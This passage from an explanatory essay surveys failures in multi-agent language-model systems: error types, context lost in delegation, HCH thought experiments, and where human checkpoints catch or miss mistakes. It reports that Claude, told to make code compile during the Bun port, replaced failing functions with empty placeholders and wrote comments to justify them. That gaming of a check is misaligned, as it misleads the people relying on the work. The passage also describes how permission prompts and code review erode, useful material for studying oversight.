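| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | |
| Accumulated errors in numbers | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
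| Leaving out earlier facts | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | |
| Failures of coordination | | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

An orchestrator can see when two reports contradict each other, but it can't spot a rounding error unless somebody repeats the calculation. The hybrid teams, which exchanged the most messages, also made more coordination errors.

### Wrong leaves, divisions and joins

The contract search can fail at three points. A leaf is wrong if a subagent reads "2028" where a contract has "2026". The division can be wrong even when every leaf is right. For example, the orchestrator might group the contracts by country and look for conflicts only within each group, so that no call compares the Belgian contract with the Benelux one. The join is wrong if the reports mention both territories but the final call overlooks the overlap. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context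 LLM?* similarly attributes the losses from splitting a text to model noise, dependencies between the parts, and the step that merges the results.

Running a leaf subtask several times and voting on the answer corrects random mistakes, as in MAKER. Voting helps less when every copy tends to make the same mistake, as when Qwen3-Coder wrote faulty code at each level of recursion.

Repeating the leaves can't repair a wrong division. Running every comparison within Belgium three times still leaves the Benelux contract unread, and running a badly worded subtask three times repeats the bad wording. Kim and colleagues give an example from PlanCraft, a benchmark based on Minecraft. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into place and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although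 the first two jobs were unnecessary. All four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent on this benchmark. On financial analysis, where agents can study news, company filings and operations separately, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than the single agent.

Redundancy can help with splitting a task if the system repeats the splitting step too. In a preliminary, recursive version of MAKER, some calls propose ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers. Other calls vote on the proposals, then on the combined answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers, and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has well-known methods that the model can propose and recognise. If the voting calls lack information about which contracts might conflict, they can all choose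 the same bad plan.

Another option is to run the whole search under different plans, such as one that groups contracts by country and one that groups them by product. The system should then keep every conflict that either search finds and check it against the contracts, because a majority vote would discard a real conflict that only one plan could reveal.

Errors in joining results can be fixed when the join has a definite answer, and an ordinary program can often eliminate them. An RLM, for example, can combine 8,515 pairs in code. Errors are harder to fix when the join requires judgement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one case, criticism from the other agents made a minority give up a correct view. In another, later stages of a chain didn't check whether the earlier evidence had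 any substance, and the chain ended with a confident estimate. Agents that read one another's answers before voting no longer vote independently, so in the first case the extra agents did harm.

The mix of errors depends heavily on the system. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failures of three systems by hand. In AutoGen-Code, 34.5% of failures came from dividing the task wrongly and 48.3% from incorrect code. SWE-Agent, which repairs software, had no failures from division. Its failures came from incorrect code (46.2%), looking in the wrong place (28.2%) and faulty edits (25.6%). The samples may have been small, since the AutoGen-Code percentages match 10 and 14 cases out of 29.

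### The failure taxonomy

The best-known classification groups failures by the part of a system's design that allowed them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts studied an initial set of 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and the team defined 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Three annotators refined the definitions until their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. Its kappa against the experts was 0.77.

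System design problems made up 44.2% of the total. These include repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing context (2.8%) and disobeying the agent's role (1.5%).

Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of failures, according to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). The paper presents these shares as results from its own runs, but its figure for disobeying the task is identical to Cemri and colleagues', so the shares are probably theirs. Misalignment includes drifting from the task (7.4%) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%). That leaves 23.5% for the third category, verification, which includes wrong verification (9.1%) and stopping too early (6.2%).

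Voting on leaves would fix few of these errors. An agent that doesn't stop when it should needs a better stopping rule, because three agents without that rule may all continue. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, one agent could end a conversation without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% rise in the success rate.

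The shares don't show how often a leaf is wrong, because Cemri and colleagues focused on failures that a better system could reduce without a better model. The records also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same labels to newer agents that can consult a stronger model, and found that the most common errors were wrong verification and ignoring another agent's input. Ignoring input made up only 1.9% of errors in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, but agents with an adviser receive more input that they can ignore.

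The 14 categories also miss many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, and 63% of them were of types with no counterpart among the 14. In a closer reading of 50 cases, 39 couldn't be described with the 14 labels.

A system can also fail even when every part passes its own check. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checks on each component can't replace a check on the whole, because interactions can produce failures that no single component shows. The contracts grouped by country are an example, since every subagent would correctly report no conflict within its group.

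### Copies of Hugh

Every voter in HCH is an exact copy of Hugh, so asking the same question three times produces the same answer three times. Hugh would have to reword the question or ask for a different method to benefit from repetition. Meyerson and colleagues similarly suggest paraphrasing a model's prompt so that copies are less likely to make the same mistake.

Christiano's later *universality and security amplification* allows the copies to vary. He imagines many copies of himself who each honestly try to help the group and correct its mistakes. By chance, a copy might turn destructive on one day in a million. In cousin_it's ten-level tree, which uses about 1.1 billion person-days, that would happen about 1,100 times. If three copies worked at each node and the majority decided, the chance of two bad copies at a given node would be 3 in a trillion. The chance of any bad majority in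 the whole tree would be about 0.3%.

But Christiano also worries about situations that affect all the copies. A persuasive bad argument, such as the one in Wentworth's bureaucracy objection, could convince all three, and then a majority vote would not help, even with an unlimited budget.

For random errors, the budget makes a large difference. Suppose an agent tree has ten children per node and two levels below the root, or 111 instances. If three copies at every node vote on how to divide the task, and then share the answers to their questions, the tree needs 333 instances. If each copy instead runs its own separate sub-tree, the tree needs

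3 × (1 + 30 + 900) = 2,793 instances.

Separate sub-trees protect better against a shared bad division, and HCH can use them at every level because it is a thought experiment. In cousin_it's tree, they would raise the total from 1.1 billion people to about 61 trillion. In an agent tree, running the 190 comparisons between groups of contracts three times would raise the input cost from $190 to $570, not counting any check on how the groups were chosen.

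An agent tree can use different models as voters, which HCH can't do if every node is Hugh. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. The decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain came from the stronger model.

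## What is lost when context is split

Voting can't make up for information that no voter has. A subagent that starts with a fresh context window avoids the clutter of the wider task, but it also misses anything useful that the orchestrator didn't write down. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how much the clutter would have hurt the subagent's work.

### How much damage clutter does

*Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models on the same questions with increasing amounts of unrelated text around the answer. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell further when the text included near misses, such as the best writing advice from a college professor when the question asked for the best advice from a college classmate.

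Newer models still show the decline. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, answered 93.5% of questions correctly when they came with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of material, but only 74.5% when they came with around 20,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens. All three did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. The questions with more material may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

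Input length may not be the main cause of lost accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) describes tests on five small open models. With neutral filler around the evidence, four of the five stayed between 97% and 100% accurate on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. A single statement that contradicted the evidence made the loss of accuracy 9 to 110 times larger. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the models behind commercial agents.

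An agent's own history contains many competing statements, such as abandoned guesses and outdated plans. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four open models on research questions. As their histories grew, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers while admitting doubt, long before their context windows were full. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its BrowseComp runs in one of these two ways, and prompting it to continue searching lowered this only to 57.8%.

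The researchers then let two of the models hand work to subagents that returned only summaries. Qwen3.5's average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.9%, more than it did with any of six methods of summarising or trimming its history. GLM-4.7's rose from 51.8% to 57.5%, but all six of those methods raised it more. Part of the improvement came from extra work, since Qwen3.5 made 57.4 tool calls per BrowseComp question, up from 21.7.

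However, some evidence suggests that when each step depends on earlier ones, a shorter context can do more harm than a cluttered one. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents on tasks of increasing length with their full history, a compressed history, and a history padded with extra text. Each time the task doubled in length, the odds of success fell by about a third with the full history and by half with the compressed one. Padding didn't speed up the decline.

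### Down and back up

Information can go missing at two points, in the task description going down and in the report coming back.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gives an example of the first. A subagent had to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate and then search for lofts there. The orchestrator had already collected some of the crime rates but left them out of the brief, so the subagent couldn't finish the comparison. It asked for the missing figures, and the orchestrator sent all 30 rates.

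This loss was easy to repair because the subagent could tell what it lacked. Other omissions are less obvious. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. In the researchers' own scaffold, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, and a coding subagent works only from the orchestrator's written instructions. About 10% of builds lost the exact names of the input or output fields.

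A single missing field can make an otherwise useful program fail. In one build, the finished program reviewed contracts but, whatever the cause, omitted a required true-or-false field, and it failed all 50 test cases in each of three trials. Srivastava and colleagues found that the hand-off problem was worse for weaker models and didn't affect the strongest ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in this scaffold and 51.7% in Claude Code, with about the same number of tokens in each.

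Information lost when a subagent reports back is harder to notice, because a report that omits an important warning looks the same as one from a subagent that found nothing to warn about.

### Cognition's argument

The best-known case against splitting context came from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In June 2025, Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, argued that developers should by default rule out designs that break either of two principles:

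- Agents should share context, including the full record of what each has done.
- Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

His example is a request for a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for the moving background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and makes the background look like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two, and combining results is also the step where models scored worst in SwarmBench.

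Yan argues that copying the user's request into both briefs may not be enough, because real requests usually develop over several messages and the orchestrator may have looked things up before dividing the work. Any detail from those messages or lookups could change what a subtask means.

He then supposes that both subagents have the orchestrator's full history. The bird and the background can still differ in visual style, because the original request didn't specify one and each subagent chooses without seeing the other's work. The first principle therefore isn't enough when subagents work at the same time.

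Yan recommended a single agent with one continuous history. For very long tasks, he suggested adding a model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions, which he said was hard to get right. He accepted subagents that only answer well-defined questions, which is how he said Claude Code used them at the time.

A single agent can also lose context. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length didn't fit the budget. The scaffold fell back on a short fragment of the history, the agents repeated finished work, and their average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemaClaw* that compaction errors are silent and that they compound, because later reasoning builds on the faulty summary and the original is gone.

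### The replies

The day after Yan's post, Anthropic published an account of its research system, in which several subagents search at once. The two companies were writing about different work, though they seemed to disagree. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, LangChain's view is that tasks that mainly involve reading are easier to divide than tasks that mainly involve writing. Two subagents searching different websites can't damage each other's results, whereas two writing parts of the same program can make incompatible choices.

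Another reply, *You Should Build Multi-Agents*, came from Cosine, a competitor. It cites the company's own system, which Cosine says scored 72% on the SWE-Lancer Diamond software benchmark. Cosine credits delegation for the result, but a score for the whole system doesn't show how well the same model would have done alone.

Experiments with parallel coding agents support a middle position. *Context as a Resource* (2026) reports that 80.0% of merged results passed their tests when agents worked in separate copies of a project, couldn't see one another, and edited separate parts of the code. It also reports that sharing context can cause failures. A single agent that handled several jobs in one context succeeded 54.0% of the time overall, but only 33.3% of the time when an instruction meant for one job, not to modify the business code, interfered with another job that required editing it.

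Cognition has since revised its position. Yan (April 2026) wrote in *Multi-Agents* that the original observations still held for groups of agents that write in parallel, but that a narrower kind of system worked, in which one agent makes all the changes while others give advice.

In one such pattern, a reviewer starts with no context and reads only the changed code. Cognition says its reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and that about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best without the coding agent's history. Yan argues that the lack of history protects it from context rot and lets it question instructions that the coder accepted. The missing context helps here because Devin still has it, and uses its fuller knowledge of what the user wanted to decide which of the reported bugs to act on.

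Devin can also now manage larger jobs by starting other Devins. According to Yan, the managers were too prescriptive at first, which caused trouble when they lacked detailed knowledge of the code. They also acted as if their children had the same information they did, and the children didn't pass discoveries back until the developers did further work. One problem Yan lists as unsolved is how a child can report a discovery that should change its siblings' work.

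### Lost in Delegation

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured these losses on questions that should suit delegation because their parts are independent. A prompt might ask for the release years of five books or the economic growth rates of four countries. Some of the facts dated from before the models' training cutoff and others from after it.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B in four set-ups. In the first, the model had no tools. In the second, a single agent could search the web. In the third, forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to give each item to an executor, a subagent running the same model with a search tool. In the fourth, optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory.

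| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts after the training cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

These averages hide large differences between models. Qwen did better with forced delegation than alone in six of its eight tests. GPT-5's scores fell the most. It gave the right year for 91 of 100 books published in 2026 when working alone, 60 under forced delegation, and 52 under optional delegation. Its score on recent growth rates fell from 89% to 35% under forced delegation. The search budget can't explain these drops, because the delegated systems could make at least as many searches in total as the single agent.

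One cause was that orchestrators rewrote the questions. The user gave only a title, but the orchestrator often added the type of work, such as a novel or a film. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 did this in up to 98% of its requests about older books, and 93% of those additions were right. For books published after its training cutoff, only 6% of the additions were right under forced delegation and 4% under optional delegation. When GPT-5 searched for the new books itself, 63% of the additions in its first searches were right.

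An orchestrator can change the question by adding a wrong detail when it delegates. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its executor to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The executor correctly answered 2015 for the song, but the user had asked about the novel. In another case, GPT-5 asked its executor about a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a new novel. The right book appeared three times in the executor's search results, but the executor guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed that answer on. A single agent can make the same wrong assumption, but it still has the user's question in its context window when the search results arrive.

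The orchestrators had instructions to write self-contained subproblems, which may have encouraged them to add details. Some of these details helped. When one orchestrator named the author of an older novel called *Sebring*, the executor found the right book.

Information was also lost when executors reported back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, the single agent saw the error and could try another source. An executor didn't always report the error, so the orchestrator sometimes sent another executor to the same site. On items where this type of error occurred, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

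Orchestrators also didn't always accept correct reports. One gpt-oss orchestrator received the correct year for a novel, 2016, but rejected it in favor of 2022, the year it had recalled. More often, orchestrators sent out the same question again, as they did after 6.4% of the correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones.

The set of new books had only 20 prompts, but the gap between GPT-5's results alone and with delegation is probably too wide to be due to chance. The tests are weaker evidence about the tasks for which people most want subagents. Looking up five dates doesn't come close to filling a context window, so the executors had little to gain from a fresh one. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may write better briefs.

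### What the remedies cost

Developers have several ways to reduce the loss, and each leaves something out.

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer brief | The orchestrator has to choose and write the background | Details that it didn't know were important |
| Shared files | Somebody has to keep them up to date | Anything that nobody wrote down or opened |
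| Full history | Every subagent reads all of it | Choices that siblings make after the split |
| Structured report | A slightly longer reply | Findings that fit none of the headings |
| Text stored in a variable | A code session, and a model that writes reliable code | The reasons behind the request |

Ruan and colleagues compared three ways of briefing subagents on 50 GAIA tasks. Subagents that received only an instruction solved 86% of the tasks, those with the orchestrator's whole history solved 84%, and those with background that the orchestrator had selected solved 96%. The first two results differ by only one task, but selected background beat both. That gain depends on the orchestrator selecting the right background. The orchestrators that Ding and colleagues tested were instructed to make every brief self-contained and to resume an earlier subagent if it already held the relevant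 context.

Shared files can spare the orchestrator from repeating itself. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents translate mathematics into a form a computer can check, the orchestrator can attach read-only files to a brief, such as a style guide, a list of statements already known to be false, or a memo from an agent that searched for useful lemmas. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a new agent starts with short files on the current state, past decisions and remaining tasks, and looks up parts of the full log when it needs them. Files can also be wrong or out of date. In the experiments in *Handoff Debt* (2026), agents that take over a coding task are told to treat their predecessor's notes as historical evidence and check them against the code.

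Claude Code's forks receive the whole conversation. Cognition also passes the full history when a smaller model consults a larger one, because the smaller model might leave out facts the larger one needs. The drawback is that forks have much more to read. If an orchestrator with a history of 100,000 tokens starts ten forks, they read 1 million tokens before doing any work, which costs $10 at GPT-6 Astra's list price. Reading ten briefs of 2,000 tokens would cost 20 cents. Reusing the shared text narrows the price gap, but each fork still has irrelevant material in its context.

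Fixed headings in a subagent's report can prompt it to mention things it would otherwise leave out. In *RobotUse* (2026), a robot-control system, a subagent reports the outcome and the reason for it, any revisions, and unresolved issues. Stojanovska and colleagues tried a simpler version by telling executors to report any pages they couldn't open. On the recent growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it scored alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 73% to 64%.

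When an RLM stores the user's prompt in a variable, its code can copy the exact words into each sub-call. If the orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* had inserted each title into one fixed question, they couldn't have turned *The Night We Met* into a song unless that question mentioned songs. A variable preserves the source text, but a decision the root makes along the way reaches a child only if the root stores it and passes it on.

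### What a copy of Hugh would lose

Plain HCH loses context by design, because each copy of Hugh sees only the question. But each copy knows everything Hugh knew when the process began. If he has spent years reading contracts, so has every copy, and he only needs to include in his question what he has learned since. Similarly, subagents that run on the same model share its training but lack what their parent has learned during the task.

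Language-model agents and HCH therefore share some losses. Hugh can't always tell which of his recent discoveries will matter to a copy, and a copy's reply leaves out most of its working. If he asks one copy to make the background of a game and another to make the bird, both have his taste but neither sees the other's choices, so the parts may still clash.

Pointers in strong HCH work much like shared files. Hugh can give a copy a pointer to the user's original request or to his own notes, and he can ask an earlier copy what it left out of its answer. Neither helps if nobody suspects that something is missing. The copy who draws the bird, for example, has no reason to open the notes on the background unless told that the two must match.

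The error with the Lord Huron song is different, because nothing in the tree's structure required GPT-5 to add a guess to the question. The executor was the same model and could have recalled most of what the guess added, but including the guess in the question turned it into an instruction. The structure also didn't require executors to leave out that a website was blocked, or orchestrators to repeat a question after a correct answer. These are habits of current models, and training might remove them.

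Hugh could avoid such mistakes by quoting the user's words and labeling his guesses. But HCH copies Hugh as he is, so if he tends to guess when he sees an unfamiliar title, every copy in the tree will too.

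## Where people check the work

A user asked when *The Night We Met* came out, meaning the novel, and GPT-5 assumed they meant the song. The user would have spotted the mistake if they had seen it, but GPT-5 put its guess in a brief to another model instance, which users don't normally read. They see the final answer, and a year alone doesn't reveal the mix-up. A human checkpoint can catch a mistake like this only if it shows people the part of the work that contains it.

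### Four places for a checkpoint

A person can check an agent's work at four points:

- **Before each action.** The scaffold stops when the model names a command, and a person approves or rejects it before it runs.
- **On the plan.** The model writes out what it intends to do, and work starts once a person accepts it.
- **On the final result.** The agent works without stopping, and a person reviews what it produced.
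- **During training.** People judge or correct a model's work, and developers train the model to match their judgements.

In the contract search, a person who checked each action would approve opening contract 1, then contract 2, and so on up to 200. Each action is harmless, and none reveals that the agent is comparing contracts only within each country. Someone reading the plan could notice that in a minute if they knew that a Belgian contract can conflict with a Benelux one. Reviewing the final result works well for the conflicts on the list, since a person can open the two contracts and look, but badly for missing conflicts, which a person can find only by searching again.

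Late checks also waste more work, because rejecting a result discards the whole run rather than the single model call that produced the plan. Rejecting a result also can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as emailing a customer.

During training, people check the work before the user's task exists. OpenAI's labellers judged book summaries so that the model would write better ones later. The amount of work they do doesn't grow with use, but their judgements cover only the kinds of task they saw. Developers can also have a model do the judging, as Gandhi and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, but then the check is no longer a human one.

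### A person at every node

HCH needs no separate checkpoints, because a person does the work at every node and reads every answer to the questions they asked. A tree with ten children per node and three levels below the root has 1,111 people. If reading an answer takes two minutes, each of the 111 people above the bottom level spends 20 minutes reading. These three levels read in sequence, from the bottom up, so reading adds only an hour in total. The readers also know why they asked each question, which helps them notice when an answer addresses the wrong one.

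Still, no one in this tree sees all the work. The person at the root reads ten answers and sees the other 1,100 only if they look for them. Each reader is also a copy of the writer, so any false belief Hugh has passes every check.

Trainable versions of HCH keep very few of its human checkers. In iterated amplification, people take part only during training, and the finished model answers in a single call, with no sub-questions for anyone to read. The remaining human checks are the training answers, random audits and the user's judgment of the result. If the people who write the training answers accept weak replies from their helpers, a model that imitates them will probably do the same.

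### Approving each command

AutoGPT's users approved one command at a time. They could read the model's plan on the screen, but their approval applied only to the command. The program also offered a continuous mode, in which it ran commands without approval and the user could only stop it.

Coding agents began in much the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default in which Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

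Most commands are routine, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

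Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier that automatically decides whether to block each action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases it allowed a command that the tester had rejected.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own files, so developers working on real projects may do better than 13.6%. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. But a tree reaches 50 prompts quickly, since it takes only three subagents that each ask 17 times.

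Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single action. A rejected plan isn't always a bad one, because the user may have wanted something else, but the 39% rate suggests that people read plans. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user knows better than anyone.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts altogether.

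On 14 August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The user goes back to approving actions by hand if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Watching and interrupting

A person who doesn't approve each action can still watch the agent and stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. The study counts interruptions per turn, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

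| Habit | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which Claude acts with no manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving actions in advance to monitoring and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Claude Code's default settings also steered new users towards approval. The figures measure how often people interrupt, but not whether they do it at the right moments.

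People seem to interrupt Claude mostly to help the work along. 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, although "corrections" may include some such cases.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. In over a third of these stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. This kind of checkpoint works only if the model notices that it is unsure, and GPT-5 apparently had no doubt when it added the song to its brief.

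People are less involved in agents' complex tasks than in their simple ones. Anthropic had Claude classify individual tool calls made by its business customers' agents. Claude found some sign of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

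### What the person at the root can see

In a tree of subagents, the user usually talks only to the orchestrator. They can read its plan and its final answer, but the briefs and reports pass between model instances. The user may be able to open a subagent's record, but nothing prompts them to.

One approval can therefore cover a lot of unseen work. If an RLM asked permission to run the loop that compares groups of contracts, the user would approve 190 sub-calls after reading a few lines of code. They could usefully check the one sentence that all the sub-calls share, but they wouldn't see any of the replies that the program then combined.

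Delegation can also make an agent's own decision look like the user's. Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code on their own computer, but the orchestrator misunderstands and tells a subagent to delete branches from the team's shared server. Anthropic points out that the subagent sees the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. An automatic classifier therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while the instruction is still recognisable as the agent's choice. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

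### One engineer and 64 agents

The Bun port is a well-documented case of one person supervising many model instances. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he was reporting on his own employer's model.

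The work used about 50 workflows, each a loop for one job, such as translating files or fixing compiler errors. In a typical loop, one instance wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran 16 instances each, or 64 in all, and Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

The final change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading it once would take a person about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Sumner spread his own checks over the whole project instead:

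1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, other instances reviewed it, and he read it over.
2. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.
3. For most of the 11 days, he read the workflows' output and changed their instructions when he saw a recurring fault.
4. Before merging the new code, he confirmed that the whole test suite was running and passing on all six platforms. He also read a lot of the code side by side with the original.

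Sumner's corrections during the run achieved something that reading individual nodes doesn't. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours, without him repairing any code by hand.

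After the merge, users and developers found 19 things that had stopped working, and the team has fixed them all. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig check also updated a list of files. Rust drops that kind of check from the version that users receive, so the list was updated only in the developers' version. Comparing the two programs line by line is a poor way to catch such bugs because the code looks the same.

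The port suited this kind of supervision unusually well. The original program specified what every file should do, and the test suite, written in a third language, contained over a million assertions. People had effectively done much of the checking in the years before the port began. Few tasks come with so much checking already done, and a search for conflicting contracts does not.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

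*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

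The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Pull requests | From | To |
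| --- | --- | --- |
| Received a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Received a human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Received an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Almost all the lost human review was review with comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving roughly twice as many without comment. These approvals resemble the reflexive ones in the permission-prompt experiment, although a reviewer can also read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

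The company's developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't draw an unusual number of quick fixes. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that these measures miss defects that take longer to surface. The increase in pull requests also dilutes the share that developers undo.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew in leading open-source AI projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of developers used AI to choose which changes to concentrate on, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. Reviewers who use AI this way can miss a mistake because the model didn't flag it.

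OpenAI said in September 2026 that over half of its successful 4–8 hour agent tasks had needed human intervention. That shows people were paying attention, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that intervention rates can't distinguish someone who understands the code from someone who sees a failure and asks the agent to try again. They argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, and propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody could, work on it would stop until somebody could.

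### Reading a tree of 1,111 nodes

Suppose one person had to check an agent tree the same shape as the HCH example, with a branching factor of 10 and a depth of 3. Reading all 1,111 nodes at two minutes each would take about 37 hours, most of a working week. If each node took 20 actions, approving all 22,220 of them at ten seconds each would take about 62 hours.

The person could read less. The table shows how long each choice would take and how likely it is to include a faulty node. The fourth column is for the case where 5% of nodes are faulty, scattered at random, and the last is for the case where the only fault is in one node at the bottom.

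| What the person reads | Nodes | Time | At least one faulty node, if 5% are faulty | The one faulty node at the bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The root | 1 | 2 minutes | 5% | 0% |
| The root and its children | 11 | 22 minutes | 43% | 0% |
| A random sample | 45 | 1.5 hours | 90% | 4% |
| Every node that divides its task | 111 | 3.7 hours | Over 99% | 0% |
| Every node | 1,111 | 37 hours | 100% | 100% |

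A random sample is good at finding faults that occur throughout the tree, such as an error in the instructions that all the nodes share. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation for their audits, where 45 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 5% would fail. But a sample is unlikely to catch a single mistake. To have a 90% chance of including one particular faulty node, the person would have to read 1,000 nodes, which would take 33 hours.

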